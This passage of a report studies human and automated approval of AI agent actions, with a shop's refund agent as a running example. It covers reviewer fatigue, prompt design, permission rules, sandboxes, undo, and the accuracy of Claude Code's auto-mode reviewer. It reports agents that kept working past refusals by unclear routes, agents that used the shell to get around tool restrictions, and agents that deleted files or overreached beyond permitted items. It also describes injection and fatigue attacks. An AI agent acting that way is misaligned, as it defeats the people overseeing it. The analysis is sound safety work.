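r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
```

A reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the rate is 50% at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

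Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan had labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A program scored each action for risk, mostly by asking a language model, and sent those above a cut-off to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired. Lowering the cut-off reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second, so the best setting lies somewhere in between:

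| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For example, suppose the shop gets 100 claims a day and the agent would wrongly pay four of them. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 sees all 100 in random order, the average catch rate is 56%, and the reviewer stops about 2.2 of the four. If a rule instead sends the reviewer only the 40 riskiest claims, and these include three of the wrong ones, the average catch rate is 94%. The reviewer then stops about 2.8, even though one wrong refund never reaches review.

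The shop should send the reviewer fewer claims only if it has a reasonably good way to choose them. If the 40 claims included only two of the four wrong refunds, the reviewer would stop about 1.9 wrong refunds, fewer than by reviewing every claim.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. Assuming that reviewers get worse with each request tends to make fewer requests look better, as Turan acknowledges. The curve also leaves out breaks, during which a real reviewer might recover.

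Turan's assumed reviewer is also much better than the testers in Anthropic's study. The reviewer's catch rate starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, while the testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% after 50 prompts. If the shop reviewer's catch rate instead fell steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 claims, the selective rule, which sends the reviewer fewer claims, would still do slightly better than reviewing everything. It would stop about 0.37 wrong refunds a day out of four, compared with about 0.32, but more than 3.5 a day would go out either way.

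Tired reviewers are also a security problem, because an attacker could bury a harmful request among many harmless ones.

### Disagreement over what is risky

A catch rate presupposes that someone has decided which actions count as harmful. Turan tested how firm such judgments are by having three reviewers label the same 125 actions as safe, needing approval or to be blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. The formula is

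```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

so 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. Most of the disagreement was about how much risk to tolerate. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45.

All three reviewers were language models that Turan had instructed to play different characters. Their disagreement therefore partly reflects the instructions, and 0.52 is weak evidence of how often people would disagree.

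In Yan's experiment, people disagreed about which unrequested actions to allow. Of the 34 participants who decided every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. About a third approved each of the other five actions, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. A traveller may be glad that the assistant phoned the airport, and excluding that action raises the group's catch rate from 60% to 68%. This objection applies less to Anthropic's experiment, because hardly anyone would want a clearly dangerous command to run.

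People are also inconsistent about what they will allow. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. In a group that also set its own permission rules, some people answered "never" to an example but then chose a rule under which the assistant would ask. They approved 24 of the 56 requests it made for matching actions. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or simply clicked "allow", and the approval records don't show which.

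Written rules seem to reduce disagreement, since the security experts in Jing and colleagues' study agreed on nearly all cases. To measure how often its reviewers catch wrong refunds, a shop would first have to write down which refunds count as wrong. Otherwise, it could mistake an employee's generosity for carelessness.

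## How to design an approval step

Staff can closely review only a limited number of requests, but the shop decides what they approve, what they see and how often the agent has to wait for them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the display alone had a large effect on how many unsafe requests people stopped.

### Actions, plans, rules and results

A person can approve a single action, a whole plan, a standing rule or a finished result:

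| What the person approves | What they can know at that moment | What can still go wrong | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | The exact tool, target and amount | Harm builds up over several actions that look harmless one at a time | Pay $60 for the kettle in order 4417 |
| A plan | The goal and the method, but few details | The agent meets a case the plan didn't cover, or departs from the plan | Refund everyone who bought a kettle from a faulty batch |
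| A standing rule | The kind of action, but no actual case | The rule covers a case that its author never imagined | Pay damage claims of up to $20 without asking |
| A finished result | Everything the agent did, if the log is complete | The harm has already happened, and some of it may be permanent | A list of the day's refunds and emails |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 59 papers and 21 agent products. Fifteen of the products paused during a run to ask for approval, usually of a single command or tool call. The reviewer sees the exact details of each action but can miss a pattern across several. For example, an employee who approves a $60 refund on each of four days may not notice that the same customer received all four.

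Approving a plan suits work with many similar steps. If a faulty batch of kettles leads to 500 refund requests, the manager can approve one procedure instead of 500 payments, and can reject a bad idea before any money is paid. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of them but only 3% of permission prompts. But a plan to "refund each customer in full" doesn't account for a customer who bought the kettle at half price or one who has already received a replacement. Code should therefore enforce the limits the manager had in mind, such as one refund per order, at most $60 each and at most $30,000 in total, and send anything outside them back for a decision. A second review at the end can also help. Devin, one of the coding agents in the survey, asks for approval of the plan and later of the finished code.

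At the end of a run, the reviewer can see everything the agent did, but an early mistake may have spoiled all the later work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair the agents' mistakes, both with a single check at the end and with extra checks along the way. A mathematical model placed the extra checks to minimise the expected time. Thirty-nine participants preferred having the extra checks, which reduced task time by 13.5% on average.

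A simpler model than theirs shows roughly how often to check. Suppose each step takes s seconds and goes wrong with probability p. Each check takes c seconds and finds every error, and the agent then redoes the work from the error onwards. With a check every k steps, the extra time per step is about

```
c/k + p × s × k/2,   which is lowest when   k = sqrt(2c / (p × s))
```

With 30-second steps, a 20-second check and an error rate of 2%, the best interval between checks is about 8 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the interval rises to about 26 steps, so an agent that is ten times as reliable still needs about a third as many checks. The formula accounts only for time, so it applies to work the agent can redo. A payment needs a check before it is made, however reliable the earlier steps are.

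### Watching and interrupting

Instead of approving actions in advance, a person can let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that many people move towards this style as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn here lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

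Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. That is probably true of some, but users who approve everything automatically have no prompts to reject, so some corrections that would have been rejections now appear as interruptions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by a model, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm was not among the top five reasons, so the figures are better evidence that people steer the agent than that they stop dangerous actions.

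Watching an agent also requires someone to be looking at the right moment. In preliminary interviews by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight participants said they were unsure when to check on the agent, even though they could take control of it. OpenAI dealt with this by requiring active supervision when its Operator agent used sensitive sites such as email. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Operator also asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks.

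Even an attentive observer may be too slow to stop an agent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. In the shop, an employee who follows a chat can step in when the agent misreads a complaint, but a refund is paid almost at once, so watching can't replace approval of the refund unless the shop also delays the payment.

### What the prompt should show

Wang and colleagues found that approval prompts varied widely in what they showed the user. By default, ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus asked for permission with almost no context. Claude Code and several plug-ins showed the raw command. Other products explained the risk, showed a diff of the changed files, or gave an expandable summary. Diffs and plans were the most informative, but they usually accompanied file edits and plan reviews. For routine command approvals, users mostly saw one line of code.

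It can be hard to tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 reports of file damage, includes a case in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt contained a shell script that tested whether the file existed, edited it, and searched the result. The script changed a single line, which would have been easy to show. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which can edit almost any text file, so a user tired of reading scripts could grant far more permission than the task needed.

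The four displays in Hossain and colleagues' experiment show how much better information helps. Each group had 20 people, who judged 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests between them:

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 32 |
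| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 44 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last display only reorganised them, stating above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. After adjustment, this layout reduced unsafe approvals by 8 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 4, so its benefit is uncertain. When a request's problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, both groups approved 7 of 30.

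People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the fuller displays. The difference could be due to chance, but a real difference of that size would matter to the shop. Suppose the agent is right 97% of the time and a wrongly rejected refund costs $40 in lost business. If the rates in the table applied, replacing the short description with the last display would cost about $2.40 per request in staff time and wrong rejections, so it would pay for itself only on refunds above about $260. If a rejected customer can send more evidence and the shop loses nothing, the break-even point falls to about $15. A button that asks the customer for more evidence may therefore be as useful as a better summary.

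The experiment's designers followed four principles: repeat the user's own restriction, show the exact action that will run, state its combined effect, and link every statement to its evidence. A refund prompt on these lines could look like this:

```
Pay $60 for the kettle in order 4417?

Claim     Arrived cracked                          [message]
Policy    Damaged goods, 30 days; delivered
          12 days ago                              [policy] [order]
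Effect    Third refund to this customer since
          June, $180 in total                      [refunds]
Undo      None after payment; an email follows

[Approve]  [Change amount]  [Ask for a photo]  [Reject]
```

Code should use the shop's records to fill in everything except the claim. The "effect" line puts earlier refunds next to the new one, which addresses the weakness of approving one action at a time. It gives no verdict on the customer. Hossain and colleagues likewise stated the effect without calling it a violation, so the reviewer could judge. A summary can still mislead by omission. In their tests, the software that finds such consequences detected 89% of violations, so a reviewer who relied on it completely would miss the rest.

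The amount and the target belong in the first line of the request because many people read little else. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 25% that they focus on the command or title. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether the action can be undone and how. The software should look this up in the system itself.

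The best preview depends on the action. A diff works for code. For an email, the reviewer should see the final text and recipient. For a database change, the reviewer should see the affected rows before and after. An arbitrary program is harder to preview, but the software can run it on a copy of the files and show the result, or limit what the program can access.

### Rules written in advance

A standing rule can replace hundreds of prompts, but people tend to make such rules very broad. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, 5% of users have a rule that allows any shell command and another 43% have one that allows any program in a language such as Python, but Anthropic doesn't make clear whether "users" here means all users or only those with a rule. It also reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

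Permission rules also tend to accumulate, because each click on "always allow" adds one. Wang and colleagues found only two products, Cursor's administrator settings and OpenClaw, that supported narrowing what an agent may do. With an expiry date, old rules would lapse without anyone having to remember them.

Yan tested whether people do better when they set their own rules. Before the simulated day of email and travel, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. The comparison group was the 34 people who decided every action themselves.

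The people with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the other group. The adjusted gap was 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32. Rules reduced the number of prompts per person from 18 to about 11, but after setup time they saved only 13 seconds on average, which could be due to chance.

The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at the time, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

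It is less clear why people with rules approved so much. The comparison is slightly unfair because anyone who chose "never" for a kind of action didn't get a prompt for it, which removed some of the strictest decisions. But even if every missing prompt counted as a refusal, the group with rules would still have approved 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already been careful. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the original 16 showed a similar gap.

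The four categories were broad, which may have pushed people towards "ask". Someone who wants the assistant to book a taxi but not a lounge pass can't answer "allow" or "never" for all spending. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The participants couldn't know which cases would come up.

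Yan suggests narrower rules, based on details such as the recipient or amount, and a preview of the actions that would still trigger a prompt. The shop can use its old claims for this preview. Before the manager approves a rule for damaged goods, a developer can run it on last month's claims and list which would be paid, refused or sent to staff. If the same customer would have been paid six times, the manager can add a limit before the shop loses any money.

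The manager probably shouldn't have to write code, but a rule in plain English needs someone or something to interpret it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems in which users set their own permissions and found none that fully combined low effort for the user, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement. In the shop, the manager could describe the rule, a developer or a model could turn it into code, and the manager could then check the list of old claims it affects.

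### What a refusal forbids

When an employee clicks "reject", that rules out one action but may not make clear whether the agent can try another way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had been debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After several refusals, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner believed the agent had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new method respected them.

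That is one person's account, but the problem is common. In 77 of the 290 reports of file damage, the agent used the shell, or could have used it, to get around a restriction on one of its tools. For example, if a rule stopped the file-reading tool from opening a file, the agent could still read it with `cat`. The user presumably wanted to protect the file's contents, but the rule blocked only one way of reading them.

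When users refuse an action, they often want the agent to look for another method. If someone refuses to let an agent install a package, a solution without the package may be ideal. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing an action and ruling out an approach. In their example, forbidding an agent to read a password file is different from forbidding it to do anything that requires the password.

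The refund prompt could offer "not this amount" and "no payment for this claim". The broader answer has to change what the code allows, since a message to the model would be only another instruction. In a shop where the agent can issue refunds, store credit and vouchers, all three can go through one function:

```
def pay_customer(claim, method, amount):
    if claim.id in no_payment:     # set by the broader refusal
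        return "A reviewer has ruled out any payment for this claim."
    return send_payment(claim, method, amount)
```

The agent can still apologise or explain the policy, but it can't offer store credit in place of the refund. The same approach works for files if the system applies the refusal to the file rather than to a particular command.

When a person rejects an action without giving a reason, the safer default depends on how much harm the agent's alternatives could do. If an employee rejects a refund, the code should block every kind of payment for that claim, because store credit also costs the shop money. If a programmer rejects a test command, letting the agent try another is usually harmless.

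### Sandboxes, drafts and undo

Developers can also avoid many approval requests by using a sandbox. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, so the agent can run commands inside it without approval. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

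In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox's limits didn't suit the task. Some sandboxes blocked tests and builds that the user wanted, while others let the agent reach important files. Several products ask whether to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and frequent prompts lead people to turn the sandbox off. Users may also turn off other protections that get in their way. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

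Undo lets the reviewer judge what actually happened instead of predicting it from a command. It would have helped in many of the reported cases, since the damage was permanent in 40% of those where the outcome was known. The researchers behind the study built a file system, YoloFS, that works in four steps:

1. The agent runs its commands normally, but YoloFS stores every change separately and leaves the original files alone.
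2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something went wrong.
3. If a program tries to open a sensitive file that no rule covers, YoloFS blocks it and asks the user. Undo can't help here, because nobody can make a program forget a password it has read.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together and either keeps or discards them.

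In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still discard them. The stored originals are the stronger protection because they don't depend on the agent noticing the damage. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate how often agents would catch their own mistakes in ordinary work. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but needed fewer answers from the user with it.

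Undoing changes to a file system can't reverse a payment or an email. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, which suggests that undo could cover almost everything else. But a model made that estimate from individual tool calls, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. In the shop's kettle run, two of the four tool calls, the refund and the email, were irreversible.

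For such actions, the shop can delay the irreversible part. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and staged execution where the task allows. The agent could write its emails as drafts and place small refunds in a queue that pays out at five o'clock. Staff could look through one list in the afternoon, with refunds to the same customer grouped together, and cancel any that looked wrong. Yan proposes a shorter delay for reversible actions, with a countdown during which the user can cancel.

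A delay makes the customer wait a few hours but doesn't require an employee to answer each request. It is weaker than an approval step, because a queued refund goes out even if nobody has looked at it. The shop should therefore use the queue only for amounts it can afford to lose, and hold larger refunds until someone approves them.

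## Automated reviewers in place of people

An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions. It works in seconds and doesn't tire. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or company has chosen otherwise.

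### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer at the shop asks Claude Code to fix a rounding error in the refund code and run the tests. The agent reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests, and then tries to install the new version on the shop's live server, which nobody requested. Anthropic describes the steps that decide what happens to each action:

1. Reading and searching go ahead without review, because they change nothing. So do actions that a narrow rule of the user's allows, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
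2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since the developer can undo them.
3. Almost everything else, including the test command and the installation, goes to the reviewer. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. The test command passes.
4. If the filter flags an action, as it probably would the installation, the model considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. The developer asked for a fix and a test, so the reviewer should block the installation.
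5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the decision.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops relying on the reviewer and asks the person. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends the run.

The slower check follows a written template. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. A company can add its own rules and list the services it trusts. Some rules now apply even if the user asks for the action. For example, Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending private code or passwords outside the company, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

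### What the reviewer is shown

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier, and a reviewer that read this might believe it. Anthropic wants the decision to depend on the action itself.

The reviewer also doesn't receive tool results, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker could hide instructions there. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. An attack would therefore have to get past that scan and then lead the agent to propose an action the reviewer would approve.

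Without the results, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether an agent that cancels a job by its number found that number in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation partly because the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test cases when it also received the explanations and results. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given the reviewer selected facts, such as a list of changed files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

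When an agent delegates a task to a subagent, the agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the agent invented would look like something the user wanted. The reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer reads the full list of its actions, in case something the subagent read has manipulated it. If the reviewer finds a problem at this point, it adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them.

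### The error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff, 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 ordinary actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if they occur independently. The agent can usually find another route, so most false alarms cause little disruption.

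The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It is about nine of the 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

Harmful actions are rare, so most blocks will be mistakes even with these rates. If one action in a thousand were harmful, then in every 100,000 actions the reviewer would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones. A user who overrules a block will usually be right, and could easily get into the habit of overruling them all.

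Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, in tests that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. That result mostly reflects the models' own resistance, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a reviewer helps. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which OpenAI has since updated.

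### Flagged sessions under each mode

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, auto mode also had a lower rate of serious unrequested harm, at 2.4% of sessions compared with 6.3% under manual approval. Its rate was lower at every level of severity. Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model scored the severity of any harm separately from how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

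Auto mode was not yet the default at the time, so people with riskier work may have kept manual approval. A bias in the other direction is also possible, because an agent can run longer in auto mode and so has more chances to do harm in a single session.

A more serious problem is that the rates are calculated only from flagged sessions. Suppose both modes have the same total number of sessions, 10 sessions in each are harmful, and the safety systems flag all 10. If the systems flag 159 sessions in total with manual approval and 417 in auto mode, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. This could happen if the safety systems often flag sessions in which the reviewer stopped the agent from doing something dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or what share of all sessions they were, so nobody outside the company can rule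 this out.

The grader may also use the same standard as the reviewer for what counts as a user request. If both models treat a vague instruction as permission for an action, the reviewer will allow the action and the grader won't count it as unrequested.

### The test on 128 ambiguous tasks

An independent test found a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks in auto mode. The tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files or branches. In each, the agent was allowed to change some items but had to leave similar ones alone, and the request often didn't make clear which were which.

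The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond the permitted items. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%, 95% interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 20% of the permitted changes. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so the reviewer made little difference overall.

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% can both be accurate because they come from different kinds of work. Anthropic's cases came from everyday sessions in which someone had noticed the overreach. Ji and colleagues designed tasks at the edge of what the user had authorised, with permitted and forbidden items next to each other. They call this a stress test and say the two rates are not directly comparable.

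They also counted every change, including those that auto mode doesn't review by design. Among the 160 changes that reached the reviewer, it missed 70% of the forbidden ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Counting only these changes removes one difference between the two studies but leaves most of the gap.

Ji and colleagues also used a different standard for a miss. They used an answer key to determine which items were off limits, whether or not the user had mentioned the limit. Yang and colleagues, who ran the same 128 tasks in November 2026, found that nearly all the forbidden actions in their runs broke limits that the agent and its reviewer had no way of knowing. A high miss rate under those conditions partly reflects vague requests.

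Their results also show that the problem isn't peculiar to Anthropic:

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% |

None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Claude Code's miss rate of 54% is lower than April's 70%, but with only 24 cases the difference could be chance. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 and then 16.

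Stronger models didn't fix this. The reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with larger models from the same companies. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one action in 24, but it refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits in the request helped much more, reducing misses from 58% to 9% across ten settings with nine models. Also giving the reviewer the tools' results reduced misses to 2%, but without stated limits, those results didn't reduce misses at all. Anthropic withholds tool results to protect against attackers. Yang and colleagues didn't test that protection, but their experiment suggests that withholding the results reduces accuracy more when the user has said exactly what the agent may do.

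### The case for replacing the person

Supporters of automated review can argue as follows:

1. People who review an agent's actions miss most of the harmful ones.
2. An automated reviewer misses fewer.
3. It does so at a lower cost in time and interruptions.
4. A reviewer's job is to stop harmful actions at a reasonable cost.
5. So an automated reviewer should take the person's place.

The first premise is true of the average tester clicking through prompts in a coding session, but not of every reviewer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best display stopped 76% of unsafe requests, and the shop can choose who reviews its refunds and what they see. Anthropic similarly calls auto mode a clear improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes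 changes to live systems themselves.

Yan's experiment with an assistant for email and travel is a useful check on the second premise because one group had an automated reviewer. That group blocked 14.5 percentage points more of the unrequested actions than the people who wrote standing rules, while the people who decided every action blocked 20.1 points more. With a few dozen participants in each group, the roughly six-point advantage of deciding every action over the automated reviewer could easily be chance, but the result is unlike the 75-point lead that auto mode had in Anthropic's study.

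Another objection is that models may miss the same harmful actions. If two automated reviewers each miss 17% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only about 3%. If both misread the same requests, they still miss about 17%, and the second reviewer adds cost without catching anything more. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, all nine models missed many forbidden actions when the request was vague, and all improved when it was precise. This suggests that the models lacked the same information, and a second reviewer from another company would lack it too.

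A hired tester who read "delete the old files" would have no better idea than an automated reviewer of whose files the user meant. But the user who wrote the request often does know, and can recognise a colleague's name in the list of files. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested people on these tasks, so the experiments don't show who would do better. They do suggest that an automated reviewer is a better substitute for an uninformed reviewer than for the user who wrote the request.

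Whether the third premise holds depends on the work. Suppose the shop's agent decides 97% of $20 refunds correctly, and a model reviews each decision for one cent. When the model blocks a refund, an employee reviews it and decides correctly, which takes $2 of working time. With Anthropic's error rates, model review prevents about 50 cents of loss per refund and costs about 7 cents. With the rates from the 128 tasks, it prevents 11 cents of loss and costs 41 cents, mostly because the model sends so many good refunds to staff. Both sets of rates come from coding agents, so the shop would have to measure its own. Having staff review every refund would be worse in either case, since it costs $2 per refund to prevent at most 60 cents of loss.

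The fourth premise leaves out two things that a person's approval can do. The first is to give permission. If the shop's manager approves a refund for a kettle that broke on day 35, the approval itself makes the payment legitimate, even though the policy allows only 30 days. A model can judge whether somebody has authorised the payment, but it has no authority to make an exception unless the manager has delegated some in advance.

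The other is to take responsibility. An employee who approves a $6,000 payment to the wrong person can be asked to explain it and may lose their job. A model can produce an explanation, but it has nothing to lose and can't compensate the customer. If the shop replaces the employee with a model, someone still has to answer for the decision, perhaps the manager who chose the model and set its limits.

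This objection is weaker when the human review is poor. An employee who has to approve 500 refunds a day can't examine them all, and blaming that person for a mistake doesn't protect any customer. A manager who chooses an automated reviewer, tests it on past claims and limits what it can approve may take more responsibility than the employee who clicks "approve". But the manager has to accept that responsibility explicitly, or the shop could blame the model and nobody would answer for the loss.

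The argument therefore supports using a model for routine prompts that people barely read, but not removing the person from decisions that could cause large losses, depend on what the user meant, or require an exception to the rules. For a $6,000 refund, the shop can have the model review the request first and then ask a manager for approval.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

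The article doesn't apply yet. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as those in Annex I. An amendment postponed the first date from 2 August 2026 shortly before that deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were delayed. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of those standards had appeared by then.

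Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises Annex III as covering specified uses in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Lewis Silkin points out that not every system in a listed field is high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants might belong to one of these fields, but an agent that refunds kettles doesn't seem to, and neither does an ordinary coding agent.

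Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this requirement. A company could probably use an automated reviewer as one of its safeguards, but Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons, so it's hard to see how a model could be the only overseer.

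The Act also requires the companies that supply AI systems to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough thought. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of this duty on those companies and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments on approval prompts fit that criticism, because better displays gave reviewers facts that a warning about bias would not have.

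The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has no legal force, goes further towards automated review. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included AI companies and government institutes. Its companion report on agents acknowledges that people can't approve every step of a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It would combine these decisions with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems, and relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The main report warns that when AI systems oversee other AI systems, people may struggle to verify that oversight.

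The shop could apply this graduated approach to its spending limit. If 300 refunds in a row are correct, the agent's error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that future claims are similar. If a review costs $2, that would justify raising the limit from $67 to $200. But reviewers can approve incorrect refunds. If the agent were wrong 3% of the time and the reviewer caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, 300 refunds would still have about a 29% chance of passing without a rejection. Before raising the limit, the shop should have someone check a random sample of paid refunds against the original evidence, with enough time to do it properly.
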